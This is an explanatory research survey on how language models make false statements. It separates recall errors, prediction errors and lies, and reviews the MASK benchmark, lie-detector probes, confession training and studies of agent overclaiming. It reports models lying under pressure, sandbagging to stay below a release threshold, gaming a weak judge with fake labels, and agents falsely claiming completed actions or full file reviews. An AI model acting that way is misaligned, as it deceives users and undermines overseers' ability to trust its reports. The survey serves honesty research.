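# Memory errors and prediction errors in tests of language model honesty

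## Three ways a model's statement can be false

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of documents, from which it learns grammar, habits of reasoning and many facts. Some of its statements are still false. Researchers have written many tests to measure how often, under headings such as honesty, truthfulness and hallucination (a loose term for a fluent, confident falsehood).

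A hypothetical chatbot has training data that end in April 2024, and a user asks it three questions in December of that year. The user first asks when Tokyo last hosted the Summer Olympics, and the chatbot answers 2020. The Games kept that year in their name but took place in July and August 2021. The user then asks who won the American presidential election the month before, and the chatbot answers that Joe Biden won a second term. In fact, Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris. Finally, the user asks whether a phone is waterproof. The chatbot says yes because the shop that runs it has instructed it to sell, but without those instructions it answers no every time.

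A test that only compares answers with the facts would record three errors without distinguishing between them. But the training data contained the correct date of the Tokyo Games many times and nothing about the result in November. It also contained the correct answer about the phone, which the chatbot gives readily when nobody wants it to make a sale.

The phone answer is a lie. The Tokyo date is a recall error, which is a false answer to a question whose answer was in the training data. The Biden answer is a prediction error, which is a wrong or badly calibrated statement about an outcome that the model had to work out because it could not have read it.

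Researchers often fail to distinguish between different kinds of false statement. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined the word as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one agreed that researchers should separate confident errors from admissions of uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

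Even the more careful terms have no settled meaning. Confabulation, a term from neurology, means a confident false account that fills a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses it for random, plausible-sounding inventions, as opposed to falsehoods that a model repeats persistently. Kim and colleagues use it in almost the opposite way, for errors that survive every rephrasing of the question. They also apply it both to facts that a model learned poorly and to events after its training ended. The clinical meaning is safer, because theirs can cover both memory errors and prediction errors.

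### Truth, honesty and belief

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give an exact form to what sets the phone answer apart. Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty is saying what one believes to be true. Suppose a question asks for the value of some quantity Y and the system answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if, by the system's own picture of the world and given what it has observed, no other value is more probable:

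Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | observations), for every possible y′

The probabilities here are the system's own, even if they are mistaken. For example, a football referee must rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time to call offside. If they wrongly report offside and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but untruthful, and nobody in the referee's position could have done better. Another referee wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes, ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal. That call is also honest, but the error comes from the referee's own mistaken belief, since the referee had all the information needed to get it right.

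A forecast can turn out false through bad luck or bad judgement. The formal definition of honesty is rather lenient here, because it treats an honest answer as a best guess. A system can assert y and pass even if it gives y a probability of only 40%, as long as it gives every other answer less. Friedl and colleagues point out that one could also read the question as a request for a probability, which would require a different definition of honesty. That reading is much more useful for forecasts.

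Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Some tie belief to internal representations and others to dispositions to behave, and Friedl and colleagues do not take a side. Tests of honesty use a working definition, under which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing rewards a different one. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) relies on a consistency check of this kind. The shop's chatbot has a belief about the phone by this definition, because its answer is always no until somebody asks it to sell.

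This definition of belief requires consistency, so a model that answers 2020 to one wording of the Tokyo question and 2021 to another has no belief about the date, and its wrong answer cannot be a lie. *HACK* (2025), which sorts errors by certainty and by knowledge, instead calls an answer "dishonest" when it fails to match the model's internal knowledge, whatever the reason. On that usage, a slip of memory counts as dishonesty. But "recall error" describes the Tokyo case better, because nothing gave the model a motive to answer 2020, and rewording the question brings out the right year.

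*Did you lie?* (2026) makes much the same distinctions in its instructions for an AI judge that looks for lies. A false statement is not a lie if the assistant believes it, and a refusal or vague reply is not a lie unless it asserts something the assistant believes is false. A true statement can be a lie if the assistant believed it was false. For example, a sales bot that expects a phone's price to fall lies if it tells a customer the price will rise, even if the price then does rise.

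Two questions therefore sort most false statements.

| | The model believes what it says | The model does not believe what it says |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer was in the training data** | Recall error: the Tokyo Games took place in 2020 | Lie about a known fact: the phone is waterproof |
| **The answer was not in the training data** | Prediction error: Biden won a second term | Lie about an expectation: the price will rise, from a bot that expects a fall |

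### Past for the user, past for the model

The rows of the table depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, and not on the date of the conversation. When the user asked in December 2024, the election was a month old, but it took place half a year after the chatbot's cutoff. Answering therefore required a forecast, even though the question was in the past tense.

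Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, encountered this in 2024. Its *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) recounts that France called snap elections that summer, and a model with training data only through April could not give users the new dates. Models on sale at the same time can also have different cutoffs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a product page, lists cutoffs of February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, January 2026 for Sonnet 5, May 2026 for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 can therefore draw on memory for an event in March 2026, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 have to predict it. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, none of the current models has training data from after June 2026, so none of them can remember last month's American midterm elections.

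A model can still get such an answer from outside its training. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that Claude will not automatically know election results but can find them through web search. The developer can also put news in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The 9 November version in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) gives the end of January 2025 as the cutoff, then describes export controls that made Anthropic suspend two newer models in June 2026. If Haiku 4.5 gets those events right, it has neither remembered nor predicted them. A fair test of memory or prediction has to exclude this information or at least account for it.

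Some answers are false because the model's training data is out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a cutoff of September 2023 that names Tokyo when a user asks, in late 2024, for the most recent Summer Olympics. The answer is false because the Paris Games had taken place by then. The paper does not call this a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data, and reserves that word for output that contradicts either the training data or the user's own text.

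This is a simple prediction error rather than a recall error. The model correctly recalled the last Olympics it knew of, but failed to work out that time had passed and another Games had probably taken place. A model that knew today's date and the Olympic calendar could have avoided the error.

Cutoffs are not sharp, which complicates these distinctions. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares three cutoff dates for each model: the developer's stated date, the date in the model's answer, and the date that testing suggests. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer states January 2025, the model's answer is April 2024, and testing suggests two dates, February 2023 and December 2024. For DeepSeek's V3-0324, the model's answer is September 2023, but tests show knowledge up to July 2024. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) includes a report that Nano Banana, a model with a documented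 cutoff of June 2025, placed December 2024 in the future.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 that gave its own cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing of any later meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers added a line to the system prompt that moved the cutoff to November 2023, the model correctly gave the date of the meeting as 15 November. It may have recalled the date from training data later than its official cutoff. The researchers concede that it could also have guessed the most likely day, because newspapers had discussed a possible November visit in October. They could not tell from its output whether it was recalling or predicting.

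A model may also have learned a newer fact and still give the old one by default. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests this with Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units. On one set of absorbed units, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89 to 100% of cases when the prompt contained no date. A question without a date would make most of the models that know about the reform seem unaware of it.

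*FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events from before its models' cutoffs and 1,802 about events from after them. It first asks each question without any supporting text to see what a model can answer unaided. This takes more work than trusting a published cutoff date, but it is much safer. Forecasting researchers need the same caution because a model can answer questions about events before its cutoff from memory. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such questions lose their value as tests of foresight.

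### When a wrong forecast is no error

If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and the day stays dry, that alone doesn't show an error, because a 70% forecast implies that the event will fail to happen three times in ten. If ten independent 70% forecasts all came true, that would be a little suspicious, because good 70% forecasts do this less than 3% of the time. But one wrong answer about the year of the Tokyo Games is enough to show an error, because it was already on record that they took place in 2021.

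The fault in the Biden answer is therefore that it expressed no uncertainty. If the chatbot had given Biden a 55% chance, the outcome alone could not have shown that it was wrong. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, go further and treat absolute certainty about the future as undesirable even when the forecast proves right. In their set-up, a forecaster sees only what was available up to its cutoff and returns an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. They base the confidence a model should have had on the final crowd forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

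Judging a model's forecasts requires many of them. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often its statements prove right. For example, about 70% of the events to which a calibrated model assigns a 70% probability happen. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a model that always assigns 100% and is always right scores 0.

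If a model gives four answers about past facts, each at 90% confidence, and two are wrong, the squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each wrong one. The score is the mean, 1.64 / 4 = 0.41. A forecaster who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin has a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, and so scores 0.25 despite having misjudged nothing.

The reason is a floor beneath the score. If an event has a true chance b and the forecaster says p, the penalty is (1 − p)² with probability b and p² the rest of the time, and the average comes to

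(p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term measures misjudgement. The second is the part of the expected score that chance makes unavoidable, which Paleka and colleagues give as the expected score of a forecaster who always states the correct base rate. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. For a recorded fact, b is either 1 or 0, so the second term is zero and all of the 0.41 is avoidable.

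A model that says 50% to every yes-or-no question about history gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin. If the correct answer to half the questions is yes, the model is also just as well calibrated. A better memory could lower the model's score to 0, but it wouldn't help the forecaster predict the coin.

Comparing a model's Brier scores on a quiz and in a forecasting contest therefore doesn't show which it is better at. The same problem arises when comparing scores on forecasts alone. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about rare events. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and ordinary on the coin flips scores about 0.125. Another has no special knowledge of the rare events but lowers the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.1 overall.

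Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. The four past-fact answers form one group with 90% confidence and 50% accuracy, so their ECE is 0.40. The coin forecaster's ECE is close to 0 over many tosses because ECE doesn't penalize uncertainty that comes from chance.

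A forecaster can be calibrated and still useless. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else has worse calibration, because 20% of the favourites win rather than the forecast 10%. The better-informed forecaster still gets a better Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

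AUROC, another measure, depends only on ranking. It is the chance that a signal, such as stated confidence, is higher for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two right answers and two wrong ones, all with 90% confidence. The AUROC is 0.5 because the confidence doesn't help the reader tell which answers to doubt. If the right answers instead have 96% and 88% confidence, and the wrong ones 92% and 84%, the right answer ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Average confidence is still 90%, far too high for a model that is right half the time. Stated confidence can therefore help identify a model's weaker answers even when the model is badly overconfident.

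The model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". If it had abstained on its two wrong facts, the Brier score on the remaining answers would have been 0.01. Bang and colleagues note that abstention keeps a model from inventing answers but adds no knowledge. Abstention also suits memory questions better than predictions. "I don't know" is a sensible reply about a date that somebody has written down, but nobody knows whether it will rain tomorrow, so a probability is a more informative way to admit uncertainty.

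### One failure or two

One hypothesis is that recall errors and prediction errors are the same kind of failure. On this view, a model always answers a question by estimating what is most likely true from patterns in its training data. The data contained more relevant patterns for the Tokyo Games than for the election, but the model estimated both answers, and got them wrong, in the same way. The proposal to define all hallucination as faulty world modelling is a version of this hypothesis.

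Under the rival hypothesis, memory errors and prediction errors are different kinds of failure. Remembering a date means retrieving a stored association, which can fail because the fact was never stored or because the model can't retrieve it. Forecasting an election means weighing many pieces of evidence against each other, and a model can do this badly even when its memory is intact.

The most direct evidence comes from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from them. If a probe trained to detect recall errors also detects prediction errors, that supports the single-failure view. If its AUROC drops to 0.5 on forecasts, which is no better than chance, that supports the other view. A success would need careful interpretation, because the probe might be detecting a general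 signal of doubt that accompanies both kinds of error without causing either.

Another test is whether the same remedies work equally well on both types of error. Kim and colleagues reason that if two types are distinct, methods for detecting and repairing them should work better on one than on the other. They find that repair is far more effective for errors that some rephrasing of the question corrects than for errors that no rephrasing corrects. This result follows partly from their method, because they sorted the errors by whether rephrasing fixes them. Comparing recall errors with prediction errors would avoid this circularity, since they differ in whether the answer was in the training data. One could train a model to abstain when it only half-knows a fact, then check whether its forecasts also improve. Improvement would suggest that the two errors are the same kind of failure, while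 no change would make it more likely that they are different kinds.

Memory errors and prediction errors may have a common cause if the models that misremember least also forecast best. But larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so the comparison has to control for general ability. Comparing subjects within one model avoids part of this problem, but even there a correlation would not prove that a single mechanism produces both kinds of error. An election forecast, for example, uses remembered facts about candidates and past votes, so a false memory can spoil it even if the model weighed the evidence soundly.

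## Telling a lie from an honest mistake: MASK and confession training

To tell a lie from a mistake, a tester has to know what a model believes as well as what it says. *The MASK Benchmark* measures both. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 1,500 scenarios that tempt a model to say something false. They published 1,000 and kept 500 private to check whether a model had merely adapted to the public ones.

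Each scenario concerns a proposition with a blank to fill in, such as "The American poverty rate in 2020 (was/was not) above 5%." The true rate was 11.4%. The model might have to act as press officer for a politician who boasts of having ended poverty, and answer a journalist who asks about the 2020 rate.

The tester first asks the model the same direct question about the poverty rate three times, with a neutral system prompt that only tells it to be a helpful assistant. If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions, such as whether more than one American in twenty was poor in 2020. A model that contradicts itself at any point counts as having no belief about the poverty rate.

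The tester then gives the model the press officer's role and asks the journalist's question once. A second language model, the judge, classifies each reply as "above 5%" or "not above 5%", and a program compares the results. If the model said "above" in the neutral conversation and "not above" to the journalist, it lied. If it said "not above" both times, it was honest but inaccurate. A reply that poverty is a complicated subject counts as evasion. A separate accuracy score compares only the neutral answer with the truth.

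The real scenarios vary in how they apply pressure. Live Science's *AI models will lie to you to achieve their goals* describes one that made GPT-4o an email assistant to Ja Rule, a founder of the fraudulent Fyre Festival. In others, the model receives an outright request for disinformation or a half-written draft that already contains a falsehood. In about 27% of the private scenarios, the prompt supplies the true fact, so the test doesn't depend on the model's memory. The testers skip the neutral questions and assume that the model believes what it has just read.

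The automatic judge is a weak point. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with its verdict on 86.4% of them, so roughly one verdict in seven is open to dispute.

### Lying rates and model size

Most of the models the researchers tested in early 2025 lied often. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of scenarios, and Grok 2 had the highest rate at 63.0%. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as failure, GPT-4o's rate rose to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. They also asked GPT-4o about its replies after removing the pressure. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases, which is good evidence that the benchmark detects replies the model itself can identify as lies.

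Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match), while honesty fell (−0.60). If false statements under pressure were mostly failures of knowledge, honesty should have risen with accuracy.

The honesty score is the share of scenarios in which the model does not lie, however, and a model can avoid lying by knowing nothing. The smallest Llama model shows the effect:

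| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest lying rate of all 32 models in the full results. But when it had a belief and took a position, it lied almost half the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the researchers excluded scenarios on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between size and honesty weakened, and in the ten-run version it disappeared. The safer conclusion is therefore that scale alone did not make these models more honest, rather than that it made them less honest.

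Some newer models do far better. Honesty scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private scenarios, ranged from 42.4% to 96.3% in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% when it could reason before answering, statistically tied for first place. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 60.1% and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6%. Reasoning seems to help some models and not others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with it and 72.3% without. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.8% at its highest, a difference within the margin of error.

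*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, an independent researcher's preview of results on seven newer models, reports that most of them still fit the old trend. But two are much more honest than expected from their training computation, and are also at or near the top for accuracy. Knowledge and honesty can evidently rise together, but developers seem to need to work on honesty separately.

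An instruction can make a model somewhat more honest. In the MASK experiments, telling Llama 2 7B to be honest and truthful raised its honesty score by 12.2%. But an instruction like this couldn't give the model a date it had never learned.

### Beliefs about the future

MASK deliberately excludes predictions. Its designers used only verifiable facts and tried to set scenarios in years that the training data covered. They reasoned that a model might otherwise take the scenario as evidence that the world had changed and sincerely revise its belief. Excluding predictions makes the results easier to interpret, but a high MASK score is therefore no evidence that a model reports its expectations honestly.

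MASK's method does not carry over easily to predictions. Suppose the proposition is that a governor will win re-election. In the neutral conversation, the model puts the chance at 60%, which the judge reduces to "will win". The model then plays an adviser to the challenger and puts the chance at 45%, which becomes "will not win". MASK's rule counts this as a lie because the two answers differ. If the model had gone from 95% to 55%, a much larger shift, the rule would have counted its answer as honest because both figures are above 50%. Comparing the percentages directly would be no better without some tolerance, since a change from 60% to 58% would count as a lie.

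The model might have had a good reason to change its estimate. A challenger's adviser has information that a neutral assistant doesn't, and the scenario may mention a bad poll for the governor. Lowering the estimate from 60% to 45% changes the odds of a win from 3:2 to 9:11. Evidence that is 1.8 times as likely before a defeat as before a victory justifies that change, and one poll could easily be that strong.

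Repeated questions cause trouble too. Suppose a model expresses its 60% belief by answering "yes" in six conversations out of ten and "no" in the other four. Three neutral answers then agree with a probability of only

0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28

In the remaining 72% of cases, MASK would find no belief and record no lie. When the three answers agree, a fourth would contradict them almost 45% of the time, even if the pressure had no effect. The two related questions would remove some of these cases. The consistency check works for the poverty rate because a model that knows the figure has no reason to vary its answer, but a model that is properly unsure about an election does have a reason to vary.

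Under a fair rule, the tester would ask for a probability and give the model the same evidence in both conversations, removing only the incentive from the neutral one. The tester would repeat both many times to measure how much the estimate varies on its own. Reversing the incentive would also help. Say the neutral estimates fall between 56% and 64%. With an identical briefing, the model puts the governor's chance of winning at about 45% when it advises the challenger and about 70% when it advises the governor. The briefing cannot explain the 25-point gap. If the model returns to 60% after dropping the role, it probably misreported its belief when it said 45%.

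That verdict should not depend on the election result. Measuring accuracy would require a separate Brier score over many elections, and the dishonesty would barely change that score. If the true chance is 60%, saying 45% adds (0.45 − 0.60)² = 0.0225 to the expected penalty, while flatly denying a known fact adds 1. A model could therefore shade its forecasts towards what its user wants to hear and lose very little measured accuracy.

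### Checking that the belief is real

Even for plain facts, the neutral answer is only a stand-in for belief. The problem is worse for model organisms, the models that researchers train to lie so that they can test lie detectors on them. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, but it may also have come to believe that it is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. *Did you lie?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, surveys seven families of these models and finds little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. This makes earlier results on lie detectors, good and bad, hard to interpret.

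The institute's researchers built 13 replacements, looked for the hidden belief in each model's written reasoning, and tested whether the belief affected tasks that never mention it. One model secretly assumes every user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form "allée" for "went", but it denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Versions of this model built on the newer of two base models acted on the assumption in 78% of such indirect tests, and versions built on the older one did so in 60%. Using the information when nobody is asking about it is much stronger evidence of belief than giving three matching answers.

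The researchers acknowledge a circularity in the test. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that are detectable somehow. A judge that read the models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is guessing). It had an advantage because the researchers had chosen examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

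Detectors that did not read the reasoning did badly on the models trained to lie. Two probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that were only instructed to lie. On the models trained to lie, the classifier fell to 0.50 and one probe to 0.52. The other probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?", did best of the three but still fell to 0.65.

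Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions as themselves and while role-playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They inferred each model's default belief from five sampled answers it gave as a helpful assistant. Most existing probes separated the characters' false answers from the assistant's true ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt.

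The team then placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the "did you lie?" probe dropped from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually ranked the false answer as more truthful than the true one. Many of the probes tracked obedience. In one test, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the team compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. All the earlier probes scored below 0.4 except one that tended to rank answers in reverse on other tests. The team trained a new probe partly on true answers that disobey an instruction, and it scored 0.98 on the role-play test.

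It is debatable whether the flat-earther's answers are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count them as lies because they contradict the default belief and would still mislead a user. The institute's researchers are more cautious, since a role may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. Many MASK scenarios also assign a role, so some of the recorded lies may be closer to acting. GPT-4o's later admissions reduce this concern but don't resolve it.

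Both groups also kept only those trivia and role-play questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the honest mistakes. A detector that flags every false statement would do as well on these questions as one that flags only lies. To tell which kind a detector is, someone would have to run it on sincere recall errors and check whether it flags them.

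### Confession training

OpenAI has tried the more direct approach of asking the model what it did wrong and rewarding it for a truthful reply. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message requests a confession. The model must list every instruction, stated or implied, that its answer should have followed, and judge whether it followed each one. It must also report any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

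Confession training differs from asking an ordinary follow-up question because the model is rewarded for its confession. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. OpenAI scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

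Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect training to favour honest confessions. Suppose a model attempting a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick, so training will favour the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily point to the offending line of code, and the judge can check it, so admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time.

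An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that weren't that length. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model became more candid in them and by the end admitted nearly every failure.

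Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Going by OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases, a 4.4% rate would mean that it concealed or overlooked 22% of its misbehaviour.

A later comparison by Barak and colleagues found that the training made the model much more likely to report its misbehaviour as a failure to comply, where previously it had often reported being unsure. Little changed when the model had behaved well, because it rarely reported false failures even before the training. However, results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to stay below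 a score that would have prevented its release.

OpenAI attributes almost all of the remaining misses to genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Recall errors are of the second kind. A model that sincerely believes the Tokyo Games took place in 2020 will check its answer against the same false memory and report that it complied. The training does not correct the memory either, because the judge does not have the right answers and rewards a well-supported account of what the model believes it did. Confession training should therefore do little for factual errors, however well it works on cheating.

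The model's sincerity in such cases is still a conjecture. It may have half-known the right date and failed to mention its doubt, or the judge may have made the same mistake and rewarded the model for standing by it. Researchers could use MASK's method to check, by taking the factual errors that a trained model doesn't confess and asking it each question again several times in fresh, neutral conversations. If it nearly always repeats the false answer, it was probably sincere, but if it often gives the right one, it had access to the fact and the confession failed for some other reason. Researchers could also show the model a reliable source just before it confesses. A sincerely mistaken model should then admit the error at once.

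It could also help to know whether a model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's, which Barak and colleagues raise as an open question. A model can draw on the internal activity that produced an answer only when the answer is its own. If it spots factual errors equally well in both, it is probably just checking the facts again. If it does better on its own answers, that would suggest it retains some trace of having guessed.

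Predictions need a different kind of confession. A model that names the wrong election winner has no information about the result, so its confession can't report the error. However, the required list of uncertainties can disclose that the model stated a guess as a fact.

### False reports of a model's own actions

Models also make false statements about what they have just done. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often described actions it had not taken, such as running Python code when it had no tool to do so. A model can only answer "did you run the code?" from its context, the text of the current session, because the answer cannot be in its training data. For an agent, the context usually includes a record of its tool calls and their results. A false account looks like confabulation if that record is missing, and more like a lie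 if the model can see it.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one way a model can come to report the result of an action that never happened. An agent normally requests an action, waits for the result and then answers. In 462 of 469 failed runs in which commercial models never used a tool, the model wrote the request and the final answer together. The surrounding software accepted the answer and ended the run before the action could take place, so the user received the model's prediction of the result, presented as a memory of it. The software was part of the cause, since Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this set-up and in 93.5% with its native one.

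*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also points to error more than deceit. Agents honestly reported that a tool had failed when they received a message saying so. They invented values mostly when their input contained no such message and they would have had to infer the failure.

Other cases are harder to excuse. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that often knew they lacked a file and still answered as if they had read it. In the worst cases, they fabricated the missing document, including medical records, and cited it as the original. *AgentDecept* (2026) gives examples from newer models under pressure. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries while cleaning out a Gmail account, deleted nothing and reported that every eligible thread was gone. GLM 5.3 FlashX invented return numbers for an Amazon order despite a series of error messages, so a visible failure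 does not guarantee an honest report. Researchers selected these cases, so the examples cannot show how common the behaviour is.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overclaiming without pressuring the models. They asked 12 recent models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full, then compared the final reports with the logs. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed full coverage and 27.5% did not mention the missed files, making 80.4% misleading in total.

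The models misled in different ways. When its review was incomplete, Claude Fable 5 claimed full coverage 73.6% of the time and hardly ever left the gap unmentioned without making that claim. Grok-4.6 claimed full coverage in only 9.8% of such cases but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. MASK would miss most of Grok's misleading reports because it counts false assertions, not omissions. Agents that falsely reported a complete review also overlooked planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

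Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid the question of intent. They call a report an overclaim if the agent's own record contradicts it, whatever the agent believed. Intent can be just as unclear in everyday use. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) includes an agent that announced "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any. It may have lost track of what it had done, or it may have known that it hadn't run the tests. A tester could borrow MASK's neutral question and ask the agent afterwards, with nothing at stake, to list the commands it ran. If the list is correct, the agent had the facts available when it made the claim, and faulty memory is a poor explanation.

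## Why models guess: the statistical theory of Kalai and colleagues

Models also give confident wrong answers when they have no reason to deceive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

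The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain such answers in two steps. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate its training text by predicting each next word. They prove that good imitation leads to some false statements even if the text contains none. Later training could remove many of these, but developers compare and select models using tests on which a guess scores better than "I don't know".

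### Writing as a harder form of classification

The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. All the plausible statements on a subject fall into two sets, a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. A base model, which has only been pretrained, gives each statement a probability. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the statements in E.

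Now set the model a classification test. Half the items come from the same source as the training data, which the proof assumes to be free of falsehoods, and the other half are random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise "rejects" it. If mis is the share of items it gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

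The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. This ratio is usually small because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often accepted statements occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the source text. This differs from calibration in forecasting, since the model never states a confidence.

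Both ways of failing the test contribute to the factor of 2. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in its output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to mis. Now suppose that the valid statements the model rejects make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's output must then be statements it would reject. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, which is very little, so nearly all of that 30% consists of errors.

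One person's birthday gives a simple check of the bound. There are 365 plausible statements, of which 364 are false. A model that was not trained on the date and gives each day a probability of 1/365 falls just under the threshold of 1/364 for every statement. It therefore rejects them all and gets the valid half of the test wrong, for a test error rate of 0.5. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate when generating a date is 364/365, also 99.73%.

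A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating only sentences it has read. But either would be a poor imitation of the source text, with a large δ, and pretraining works against a large δ. If a model gives accepted statements too much probability overall, it can imitate the text better by scaling down all their probabilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. A database of questions and answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

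### Facts that follow no pattern

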